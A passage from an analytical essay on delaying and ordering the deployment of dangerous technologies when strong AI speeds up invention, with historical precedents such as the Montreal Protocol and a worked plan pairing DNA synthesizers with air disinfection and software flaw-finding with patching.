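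A company may be able to avoid a rule by moving only one step of its work abroad. CenterWatch's *Safety and Efficacy of Klotho and Follistatin Gene Therapy* describes a trial in which participants receive the injection outside the FDA's jurisdiction but can have their blood and memory tests in the United States.

Closing such a loophole can be expensive. Honduras repealed the law behind Próspera in 2022, and its Supreme Court ruled zones like it unconstitutional in 2024, but Próspera was still recruiting companies in 2026. Próspera's investors have brought claims of about $10.7 billion against Honduras, according to *Próspera, Isla de Roatán, Honduras* (Vivar Espinosa, 2025).

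Private companies are also working on ways to cool the planet with reflective particles. The American start-up Make Sunsets releases balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. After the company launched balloons in Mexico, the Mexican government announced in 2023 that it would ban such experiments, and the company moved its launches to the United States. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) still described Make Sunsets as a balloon business in September.

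The balloons release far too little sulphur dioxide to affect the climate. In 1991 the eruption of Mount Pinatubo put about 15 million tonnes of it into the stratosphere and cooled the world by about half a degree. If each balloon carried two kilograms, it would take 7.5 billion balloons to release as much.

Stardust, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, has raised $75 million to develop its own sunlight-reflecting particles and systems for spreading them from aircraft. It told reporters that it would supply governments with tools and data and did not plan to deploy the technology itself, according to Infostart's *Klímavédelem* (2026). In March, IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported that the company planned its first outdoor experiments for as early as April. Douglas MacMartin, a researcher at Cornell University, thought the company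 was moving much too fast.

Far fewer actors could cool the whole planet than could launch a balloon, because cooling it would require special aircraft and years of flights. A researcher featured in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) found that rogue players were unlikely to take control of the world's temperature. So the effective delay probably depends on governments. That is only partly reassuring, because *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) argues that states and companies increasingly pursue these technologies for strategic advantage while governance lags behind.

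### Harms that stay with the user and harms that spread

Regulatory arbitrage matters much less when the person who takes the risk also bears the harm.

| Technology | Who bears most of the harm | Can others tolerate early use elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved gene therapy for adults | The patient | Often, if the clinic reports its results |
| Edited embryos | The child, and perhaps later generations | Rarely, because the child can't consent |
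| A few balloons of sulphur dioxide | Almost nobody | Yes, though others may copy them on a larger scale |
| Large-scale sunlight reflection | People in many countries | No |
| Engineered virus | Potentially everyone | No |

When a technology can harm only its users, early use abroad can help everyone else by showing what goes wrong, but the evidence is often limited. For example, MedPath lists a completed Minicircle trial on Roatán with a target of 43 participants. Even if all 43 took part and none had a serious side effect, the true rate of such effects could be as high as about 7 per cent.

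Others can learn from a failure only if they hear about it. *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that a leading Chinese medical university was investigating a young girl's undisclosed death in an experimental trial. A clinic that sells treatments has even more reason to hide a death. Governments could respond by setting conditions on the parts of the work done within their borders. For example, the United States could let companies run blood tests for offshore trials only if they registered the trials and reported every death.

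Large-scale sunlight reflection is also dangerous because other countries could come to depend on whoever started it. Greenhouse gases would keep building up while the particles hid their effect. If a war or financial crisis then stopped the flights after several decades, the hidden warming would arrive much faster than people and ecosystems could adapt. Other countries might have to keep the programme going even if they had opposed it from the start.

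### What discourages early deployment

A company that wants to sell in a large market has to follow that market's rules, and following them everywhere may be cheaper than making two versions of a product. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012, because European Union rules often spread this way. American rules on DNA screening may spread the same way.

Withholding market access is a weak restraint on companies whose customers can travel. Pharmaceutical Technology reports doubts about whether the FDA would accept data from Próspera, in Honduras, as grounds for approving a gene therapy. This should discourage companies that want to sell in the United States from deploying there first. But Unlimited Bio, a company in Próspera, says most of its patients come from outside Honduras, so it can earn money there without entering the American market.

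Liability works best when victims can identify who harmed them and reach that person's assets. A patient injured by an injection can usually identify who is responsible, though suing a foreign clinic may be difficult. A farmer who lost a harvest to drought after another country released particles would have to prove that the particles caused the drought.

Insurance can make companies more careful before anything goes wrong. Próspera relies on it to enforce its rules, according to la diaria's *Próspera*. An insurer that has to pay for injuries will charge more for a dangerous treatment or refuse to cover it. But an insurer has little reason to care about losses it won't have to pay for. Suppose a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but if the policy pays at most $10 million, the insurer's expected cost is only $10,000.

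Suppliers can refuse to sell to someone who ignores the rules, but they can also help that person work. La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* reports that Próspera announced an agreement in July 2026 with the Brazilian life-science arm of Merck KGaA, a German company. Merck would help researchers in Próspera obtain laboratory supplies and training. Such agreements could make the clinics safer, but they also make it easier to work outside countries with stricter rules.

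Scientists also risk their careers. Other researchers condemned He Jiankui, and he lost years of work as well as his freedom. That risk probably discourages people who need university jobs, grants and colleagues, but it is less of a threat to someone backed by a private sponsor or by a government that wants the technology. Benjamin Hurlbut, an academic who has known He for years, said China now seemed to see him as a potential asset.

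Treaties can constrain governments, which are hard to sue or exclude from a profession, but they often leave gaps. Members of the UN biodiversity convention have agreed on what amounts to a moratorium on large-scale climate interventions, but the moratorium does not clearly forbid small commercial experiments, and the United States has never joined the convention. A treaty can put pressure on non-members by restricting trade with them, as the Montreal Protocol did for ozone-damaging chemicals.

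All these restraints work best on people and states with something to lose. A planner should ask which restraints would affect the actor most likely to deploy first. Against a terrorist group, the planner has to rely on controlling materials, finding the group or having the protection ready.

### Rivalry between states

A state may deploy a technology that it would prefer nobody to use, because it fears that a rival will use it first. In a simple model, it waits only if

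Loss from deploying too early > chance that the rival goes first × loss from being second

Suppose a state would lose 10 by deploying before the protection is ready, and 40 by being second. It will wait only if it thinks its rival has less than a 25 per cent chance of going first. The rival makes the same calculation, so suspicion alone can start a race that both would rather avoid.

A lead in AI makes waiting safer, because the rival is less likely to deploy soon. But until the rival catches up, the leader could also gain more by deploying a technology the rival can't counter. A state that expects to lose its lead in six months may decide to deploy before then. Even a patient leader would lose its lead before many protections were ready. If a protection takes two years and the lead lasts six months, the rival could deploy during the remaining 18 months.

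A leader could instead use its advantage to make others keep to an order of deployment. It could withhold chips and AI services, use AI to find secret programmes, and share protective technology with countries that comply. It could also threaten those that don't.

The case for this is that one actor would decide instead of twenty. Bostrom and colleagues show that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide for the group, removes most of the losses from the curse. In the earlier example, the chance of a wrong decision would fall from 64 to 5 per cent. A leader could also act much faster than twenty governments could negotiate a treaty, which matters if inventions arrive months apart.

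However, the tallest-decides rule does not protect against the biases of whoever decides, according to the same paper. The model also assumes that everyone acts for the common good. A powerful state would be tempted to call its rivals' technologies dangerous and its own protective, and other countries could do little to correct it.

Trying to enforce an order could also make a rival hurry. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that China naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". If the rival expected the leader to make its advantage permanent, it might deploy early or attack while it still could. Even a large lead may not be enough to make a rival accept an order. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years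 after 1945, but it could not persuade the Soviet Union to accept its plan for international control.

Enforcement by a leader seems most promising against small groups and weaker states, when the technology needs materials that inspectors can find and most governments already want to delay it. It is much less promising against a major power that is only a few months behind. In that case, the leader would probably need an agreement that the rival also wanted to keep.

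### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China began high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023. At a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and steered the discussion to export controls. That November the two countries still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Both governments became interested in talks again in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed them.

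After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, though the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Both said the next exchange would take place no later than November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to share.

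In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said a likely incident would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allowed. He said China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up.

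In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said work on the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the two governments were still developing the channel.

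The announced terms do not commit either government to delay a dangerous technology or to deploy a protective one first. An incident channel would mostly help after something had gone wrong. The exchange on testing could do more to preserve the order of deployment. If both countries came to trust the same tests, each would have less reason to fear that the other was about to release a technology that it was holding back itself.

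## What past attempts to delay or sequence technologies achieved

Scientists and governments have held back several technologies, and at least twice they required something else to happen before the delay could end. The table compares four well-known attempts.

| Technology | Who held it back | For how long | What had to happen first | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Researchers, then their main US funder | 7 months until a meeting, 23 months until guidelines | Agreement on safe containment | Most work resumed under the guidelines |
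| CFCs, which damage the ozone layer | Governments, by treaty | Permanent phase-out: 1996 in richer countries, 2010 in poorer ones | Industry had to have substitutes by fixed dates | Still in force |
| New genetically modified crops in the European Union | A group of EU governments | About five and a half years | Nothing that bound them to resume | New rules, under pressure from a trade dispute |
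| Supersonic flight over the United States | One US agency | Since 1973 | Nothing that bound the agency to lift the ban | A presidential order in 2025 and a proposed repeal in 2026 |

All four delays took effect, so they are no guide to how often people try to impose a delay and fail.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. In July 1974 eleven scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique. There is no record of anyone openly breaking the pause.

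About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the paused recombinant DNA research could restart with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the researchers it funded in June 1976. For some riskier experiments, researchers had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. No such strain existed when the pause began, so Roy Curtiss's group in Alabama had to develop one. The protective technology therefore came before the risky one, much as it would under a conditional licence.

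The guidelines also barred researchers from releasing altered organisms outdoors. The NIH began to relax its laboratory rules in 1978, after years of experiments without any sign of harm, but the first authorised outdoor release did not happen until April 1987, partly because of lawsuits. Outdoor use was delayed by almost eleven years, compared with less than two for the pause on research.

The pause was easy to keep because few laboratories could do the work, most of them needed grants, and they lost little by waiting. Compliance weakened once a valuable product seemed within reach. In early 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the results and repeated the work with a certified carrier. The pause also did not restrain the Soviet Union, which in the same decade was secretly applying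 genetic engineering to biological weapons.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required richer countries to freeze consumption from 1989 and halve it from 1998. As substitutes appeared, members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, then moved the deadline to the start of 1996.

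Under the Montreal Protocol, poorer countries that used few CFCs could start cutting their use ten years later, and richer countries paid into a fund to help them convert their factories. The treaty took effect only once at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to make cuts alone.

The CFC phase-out is the nearest precedent for a deliberate order of deployment, but governments tied it to dates rather than to a measured supply of substitutes. That was probably wise, because the companies that made CFCs were also best placed to invent their replacements. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely, and revived it in 1986. If the treaty had let companies sell CFCs until substitutes were ready, they would have had a reason to develop them slowly. A coverage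 condition works best when the applicant gains from meeting it, so a fixed date is better when the applicant can profit from stalling.

The first substitutes still damaged ozone, though less, and the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that followed are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members agreed to cut HFCs too.

The Montreal Protocol is a poor precedent for dangers like an engineered virus, because each country that gave up CFCs reduced the damage even while others kept using them.

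### Two delays with no rule for ending them

From October 1998, EU governments approved no new genetically modified crops because enough of them voted against applications or left them waiting. They did not pass a ban. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified products and tracing them through the food supply. But nothing obliged governments to start approving crops once the rules existed.

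The United States, Canada and Argentina filed a case at the World Trade Organization in 2003. The labelling and tracing rules applied from April 2004. The next month the European Commission approved imports of a modified sweetcorn, after the governments had again failed to agree. In 2025 EU farmers still grew only one modified crop commercially, a maize approved in 1998. Labelling could not address the objections of many Europeans, who opposed the crops themselves. Meanwhile, the world's farmers roughly tripled the area under modified crops between 1998 and 2004, to about 81 million hectares.

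The American ban on supersonic flight also began with public opposition. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) subjected Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for six months. The share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 91 to 73 per cent, according to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land.

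The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the agency limited aircraft speed rather than noise because researchers in the 1970s could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom. Officials already thought that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and they offered special permits partly so that manufacturers could prove it. But no rule specified what would happen if a test succeeded. The FAA proposed take-off and landing noise limits for supersonic aircraft in 1990 and 2020. It withdrew the first proposal and set the second aside while it worked on an international standard.

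President Trump's June 2025 order, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the FAA 180 days to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. The deadline was 3 December, but the agency did not publish its proposal until 2 July 2026, according to *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (National Law Review, 2026). The proposal would replace the open-ended ban with a conditional licence, allowing operators to fly at supersonic speed if they showed that the pressure of any boom at the ground would not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot, about an eighteenth of Concorde's. Regulators who can't yet set a safe limit could at least accept a legal duty to set one by a certain date.

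AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests that regulators are slow to end delays because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for holding back something good. This incentive makes regulators reliable at delaying a dangerous technology but poor at deciding when to release it.

### How researchers collected other cases

The research group AI Impacts collects cases of what it calls resisted technological temptations. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as situations where someone might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The group looked for cases by brainstorming, asking other people and reading. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group had investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering, and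 trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It lists CFCs and modified crops only as plausible cases that the group had not yet studied.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has a much longer preliminary list of about 160 candidates, many of which still need investigation. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes cases ranging from nuclear-powered aircraft to an abandoned Soviet computer network, and includes most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered.

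Neither collection is a random sample of attempts at delay, so nobody can calculate a success rate from either. Maas thinks such lists probably miss many cases, because people remember the weapons that appeared and forget the ones that nobody built. He adds that people too readily assume an abandoned technology would never have worked. Both are fair reasons to think restraint is more common than it looks, but they don't show how often delays hold when someone has a lot to gain by breaking them, which a planner needs to know.

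An overall success rate can be misleading if most of the delays it counts were easy to keep. Suppose people attempt 100 delays. In 80 of them, nobody has much to gain by breaking the delay, and 60 hold. In the other 20, somebody has a great deal to gain, and only 4 hold. The overall success rate is 64 per cent, but a planner should expect a rate of 20 per cent when somebody has a great deal to gain by breaking the delay.

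These collections also differ from an order of deployment because many of the technologies on Maas's list never reached a working design. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than proliferation, which begins once the designs and skills exist. An order of deployment starts after invention, when regulators face the harder task of preventing proliferation.

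### How much there was to gain

The value society gives up by waiting can be a poor measure of how tempted developers are to proceed. AI Impacts estimates that deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month, with benefits in the billions or trillions of dollars, but it is not clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more. The group calls this uncertainty about who would have received the benefits the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

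The same doubt applies to the four delays in the table. Berg's colleagues gave up a few kinds of experiment for less than two years. CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales, and the company could hope to sell the substitutes. European shoppers had little to gain from crops designed mainly to help farmers control weeds and insects.

The supersonic ban is harder to classify. Popular Science reports that economists doubted before 1971 that the American supersonic airliner would ever pay for itself. Concorde was allowed to cross the Atlantic at full speed, but only two airlines flew it, both state-owned at the time, which suggests weak demand. Dourado and Hammond (2016), in *Make America Boom Again*, instead blame the ban for the industry's failure to develop. In *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, Boom Supersonic accepts that the 1960s airliner had little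 hope of profit, but argues that the ban ruined the market for small supersonic business jets because three quarters of business-jet miles are over land. Boom has an interest in blaming the ban because it wants to sell supersonic aircraft, but the figure is a good reason to think that the ban mattered for business jets.

Both sides may be partly right, because a delay can keep demand low. AI Impacts describes how nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition from about 1970 slowed construction and the learning that came with it. The plants stayed expensive, so fewer people wanted them. If something similar happened to supersonic aircraft, the ban became easier to keep the longer it lasted. A planner could hope for the same effect with a dangerous technology that improves mainly through use. But AI might improve many designs in simulation,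 without any sales, and then the temptation to deploy them would grow during the delay.

Maas lists features that seem to have made restraint easier in the past: a long development path with an uncertain payoff, no profitable uses along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. A dangerous technology that already works and that several companies could sell next year would lack at least the first three. A planner should give little weight to the success of earlier delays when considering such a technology.

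### With a tenth of the time

The Montreal Protocol took effect about fourteen and a half years after Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs. If AI had made CFCs develop and spread ten times as fast, they would have reached the same point in roughly 17 months. Formal talks on the protocol began in December 1986, and the treaty came into force 25 months later. If people had still negotiated at that speed, the treaty would have come eight months too late even if talks had opened on the day of the warning. Governments would also have lacked the years of research and argument that persuaded them to negotiate.

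A voluntary pause could still start in time, since Berg's group took only about three months to meet and publish its letter. Keeping the pause going would be harder. If researchers could make ten times as much progress in a month, they would give up as much progress in a 23-month pause as in 19 years at the 1974 pace, and far more of them would be tempted to break it. People could not simply shorten the pause to match, because Curtiss's weakened bacteria would still have taken months to develop and test.

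Of these delays, the European halt on approving genetically modified crops would work best if technologies arrived much faster. Companies already needed approval before they could sell a modified crop, so governments could start the delay by withholding it. Ending the delay was slow because the labelling and tracing rules took almost five years from the June 1999 declaration. At ten times the pace, governments would have had about six months to finish those rules.

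The FAA took nine years to get from its sonic boom tests over Oklahoma City to a ban on civil supersonic flight over land. A tenth of that time is about eleven months. In 2025 and 2026, the agency took 13 months just to propose a replacement for the ban, even under a presidential deadline.

Refusing permission is therefore quick, but agreeing on new rules is slow, whether those rules impose a delay or lift one. Planners should require approval by law for broad classes of dangerous technology before anyone invents them, and write the test for release at the same time. Otherwise, the rules may come too late to delay the technology, or the delay may continue long after the protection is ready.

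### Signs that an order is failing

Exemptions are often the earliest sign that a restriction is failing, but their trend matters more than their size. When richer countries were due to stop using methyl bromide, an ozone-damaging soil fumigant, in 2005, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its baseline consumption. The amount then shrank year after year, and the last American exemptions for growing crops covered 2016, so the large initial exemptions did not mean the phase-out had failed. Exemptions are worrying when they grow, or when holders renew them without testing a substitute.

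Companies moving abroad are another sign, though usually a late one. The German chemical company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina in 2012, more than a decade after the European halt began. Planners would get an earlier warning by tracking where companies run their first trials and file their first applications.

Missing an early coverage target can reveal a problem well before the final deadline. Suppose a protective technology covers 10 per cent of suppliers and must reach 90 per cent in four years. On the S-shaped curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn, it should reach 25 per cent after one year and 50 per cent after two. If it reaches only 15 per cent after one year, it is on course to take about nine and a half years instead of four.

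All these checks depend on honest figures. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. Scientists caught the cheating only because they could measure the gas in the air without asking the producers. Even so, they published the finding about six years after the rise began, which would be far too late for a two-year delay.

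Political pressure to change the threshold is harder to measure. Officials may redefine "sufficient" coverage just as a target comes due, or legislators may call a rule outdated before anyone has tested a replacement. A planner can make such changes harder by writing the response to a shortfall into the licence in advance. For example, if coverage falls below the planned curve for two quarters in a row, the next stage of the dangerous technology's release is automatically delayed, and anyone who wants to keep the original date has to win a public vote.

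## A worked plan for three inventions

Suppose strong AI produces three inventions in the same month: a device that disinfects indoor air, a desktop machine that makes long pieces of DNA, and a method for finding flaws in the software that controls power stations and factories. The machine would be dangerous if anyone could buy one, as would the method once outsiders knew it. Every duration, cost and probability in this example is an assumption unless it has a cited source.

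The device and the machine form a pair because someone could use DNA from the machine to engineer an airborne disease, and the device could contain the outbreak. It could do so once it runs in the rooms where three quarters of transmission takes place, so the official in charge sets that as sufficient coverage. The device would do nothing about a disease that spreads through water or insects. The flaw-finding method forms a separate pair with the repairs to the software.

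### The device and the DNA machine

The table splits each gap into its parts, in years. Strong AI makes thinking and learning ten times faster and changes nothing else.

| Part of the gap (assumed) | Device, human pace | Device, strong AI | Machine, human pace | Machine, strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking and learning | 2.2 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Waiting for consent | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
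| Production and installation | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 |

The machine's gap was almost entirely engineering and laboratory know-how, so the order reverses unless the official acts. The next table adds one measure at a time.

| Case (all figures assumed) | Protection takes effect after | Harm can begin after | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device and machine at human pace | 6 years | 8 years | +2 years |
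| Strong AI, no other action | 4 years | 1.5 years | −2.5 years |
| With advance purchase of the device | 2.5 years | 1.5 years | −1 year |
| With a licence for the machine as well | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | +1 year |
| With control of the machine's inputs as well | 2.5 years | 4.5 years | +2 years |
| The same, but one capable country declines to license | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 0 |
| Flaw-finding method and repairs | 9 months | 4 to 7 months | −5 to −2 months |

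Advance purchase saves a year of production time, because manufacturers build factories early, and another half a year because building owners hesitate less. These savings would be optimistic for today's far-UVC lamps. The *Roadmapping Workshop Report* (2024) notes that the only widely available kind scales poorly in cost and that it is uncertain whether LEDs could replace it. An estimate quoted in *Are Far-UVC Interventions Overhyped?* puts the cost of upgrading the air in American public buildings at $120 billion to $420 billion. A commenter on that post guesses that those buildings might account for less than a tenth of transmission, in which case upgrading them would fall far short of sufficient coverage.

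For two years, the licence lets only vetted laboratories buy the machine. It works only if it is in force before the first harmful use, so legislators who started after the invention would have at most 18 months. In the United States, they would probably first have to determine who has the power to regulate such machines. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, asks Congress to clarify this.

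For input control, the official relies on the chemical cartridges that the machine needs. The Center for Health Security (2024) advises makers of desktop DNA machines to sell such supplies only to legitimate users, including people who bought their machines before any rules applied, and to track machines that change owners. *Towards Hardware-Governed Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (Srimokla and Petrie, 2026) proposes a machine that will not run without a regulator's digital signature. The design, which is still only a proposal, also monitors the synthesis itself, since an attacker could submit a harmless sequence and then tamper with the machine to make a different one.

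If one country that can make the machine declines to license it, the two years gained by licensing are lost everywhere. Protection would then take effect on the day of the first harmful use, leaving no margin for error.

### The flaw-finding method

A licence would not help with the flaw-finding method, so the official relies on secrecy. The official assumes that secrecy lasts 4 to 7 months, the lag AISI measured for open models' hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3. If secrecy lasted that long, the margin would be minus 3 to minus 2 months.

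Weaker versions of such a method already exist. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) describes a tool that the security firm Forescout built with generally available AI models. The firm found 99 flaws in ten pieces of networking software used in industrial and medical equipment. This took about 90 hours, most of them spent checking the results, whereas an earlier project had needed about nine months of manual analysis. The tool found only 33 of 82 known flaws, so a second finder may miss many flaws that the first one found.

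Much of the nine months a repair takes comes after somebody has written the fix. Agarwal's *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery* describes flaws that an AI-assisted review found in software for electrical substations. The maintainers began fixing them within a day, but did not publish a release containing the fixes until 76 days after the first fix. Equipment makers then had to build the release into their products and test it, and operators had to wait for a maintenance window.

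If the nine months include a similar 76-day wait, removing it would shorten the repair to about 6.5 months. The margin would then be between -2.5 and +0.5 months. To be confident of a positive margin, the official needs repairs to take less than four months, which means paying for faster testing and for crews to visit the plants.

Publication rules could shorten the period of secrecy. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, because it expects other models to find them too, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). If it applied to these plants, a 30-day deadline would end the secrecy three to six months early, but Anthropic says it will agree on separate timelines with vendors for critical infrastructure.

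Some equipment will never be repaired. For example, one product Forescout examined came from a company that had closed. Operators can disconnect such equipment. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises taking old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them properly. Disconnection works quickly but leaves attackers other ways in. In a 2026 survey described in Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a*, 24 per cent of respondents named removable media, such as USB drives, as an entry point into industrial networks.

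The alternative is to ask AI companies not to look for the method. This helps if every developer close to finding it agrees, or if the others would not think to look until they heard it existed. But if a rival would find it in 4 to 7 months anyway, a company that held back alone would not delay the harm, and defenders would lose their head start.

### Varying one assumption at a time

The next table starts from the full plan for the device and the machine, with its margin of plus 2 years, and changes one assumption at a time.

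| Assumption | In the plan | If it goes badly | Margin | If it goes well | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay from the licence | 2 years | None, because one country declines | 0 | 3 years | +3 years |
| Device's gap after advance purchase | 2.5 years | 4 years, because the purchase saves no time | +0.5 years | 2 years | +2.5 years |
| Machine's gap before any controls | 1.5 years | 0.5 years | +1 year | 2.5 years | +3 years |
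| Delay from input control | 1 year | 3 months, because AI finds a substitute | +1.25 years | 2 years | +3 years |
| Speed-up of thinking and learning | Tenfold | Unlimited | +1.5 years | Fivefold | +2.5 years |

A one-year error in any of the delays changes the margin by a year, so the assumptions that could be furthest off matter most. Here, that is the two-year delay for the licence, because a single country can remove all of it. The speed-up from AI matters least, because thinking takes up only a small part of either gap by this stage.

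None of these changes makes the margin negative by itself. But if the licence and any other assumption both fail, the protection comes too late. For example, if the licence and advance purchase both fail, the margin is minus 1.5 years.

The official should therefore work hard to persuade the country most likely to decline. To make up for the lost licence with the device alone, the official would have to cut the device's gap from 2.5 years to six months, but production and installation take 1.3 years even with advance purchase.

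For the flaw-finding method, the official's best option is to shorten the repair time, because there is no reliable way to make the secrecy last longer. Cutting the repair time from nine months to four would bring the margin to between zero and three months.

### What to measure each quarter

The official should decide in advance what would count as bad news and what to do about it.

| Measure | Trigger (assumed) | Change of plan |
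|---|---|---|
| Share of transmission that takes place in rooms with a working device | Below the planned curve for two quarters in a row | Delay the next stage of the machine's licence and order more devices |
| Share of inspectors' unlicensed test orders for machines or cartridges that suppliers fill | More than 1 in 20 | Suspend those suppliers and stop counting on the extra year from input control |
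| Laws and first sales in every country able to make the machine | One country allows open sale | Remove the licence's two years from the margin and move money to the device |
| Time from confirming a flaw to installing a working repair in 90 per cent of plants | More than 4 months | Pay for repair crews and disconnect the most exposed equipment |
| Reports of the same flaw from unconnected finders | One | Treat the secrecy as over and warn operators that day |

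Low coverage early on can be normal. If coverage follows an S-shaped curve from 1 per cent at month 6 to 75 per cent at month 30, it should be only 4 per cent at month 12, 15 per cent at month 18 and 42 per cent at month 24. Orders and factory output would give an earlier warning of a delay than coverage would.

A lamp in a busy waiting room prevents more infections than one in a storeroom, so counting devices isn't enough. The official could use a simulation to convert the number of installed devices into a share of transmission. The modelling group MRC-IDE has built one, called helios, for far-UVC lamps outside the home.

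Counts of software repairs are unreliable. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed as patched 629 of the open-source flaws it had disclosed, nearly three times the 217 that Garrity counted that month. Official registers also miss many flaws. Forescout found 134 vendors that had published flaws in industrial products for which the US cybersecurity agency had issued no matching advisory. None of these figures shows whether a plant has installed a patch, so the official should send inspectors to a random sample of plants.

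The inspectors should also test whether the patches work. The share of open-source fixes on GitHub later reported as broken rose about eightfold in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (2026). The webmail project Roundcube patched one flaw in March but needed further fixes in May, July and August to close the gaps the first patch had left. If the official had stopped the clock in March, the repair would have looked five months faster than it was.

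The number of industrial devices reachable from the internet is also worth tracking, because operators can reduce it without waiting for a patch. Geller (2026), in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow*, reports that the number was still rising that October, despite hacking campaigns and published warnings.

### What a single margin leaves out

A margin of plus 2 years is less safe than it sounds. Suppose the typical error is one year for the device's gap and a year and a half for the machine's, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The protection then has about a 13 per cent chance of coming too late. If there is also a 30 per cent chance that one country declines to license, which would raise the chance of lateness to 50 per cent, the overall chance is about 24 per cent.

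The invention dates are also uncertain. The machine might arrive a year before the device, which would halve the margin. Even specialists misjudge such dates. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. But GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

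The delays may also be linked. The licence's two years and the input control's one year add up only if a misuser starts looking for cartridges after getting a machine. Someone who looked for both at once would face only the longer delay, and the margin would be plus 1. The two controls can also fail together, because a country that declines to license the machine probably won't control the cartridges either. If its factories can make cartridges, the margin falls from zero to minus 1.

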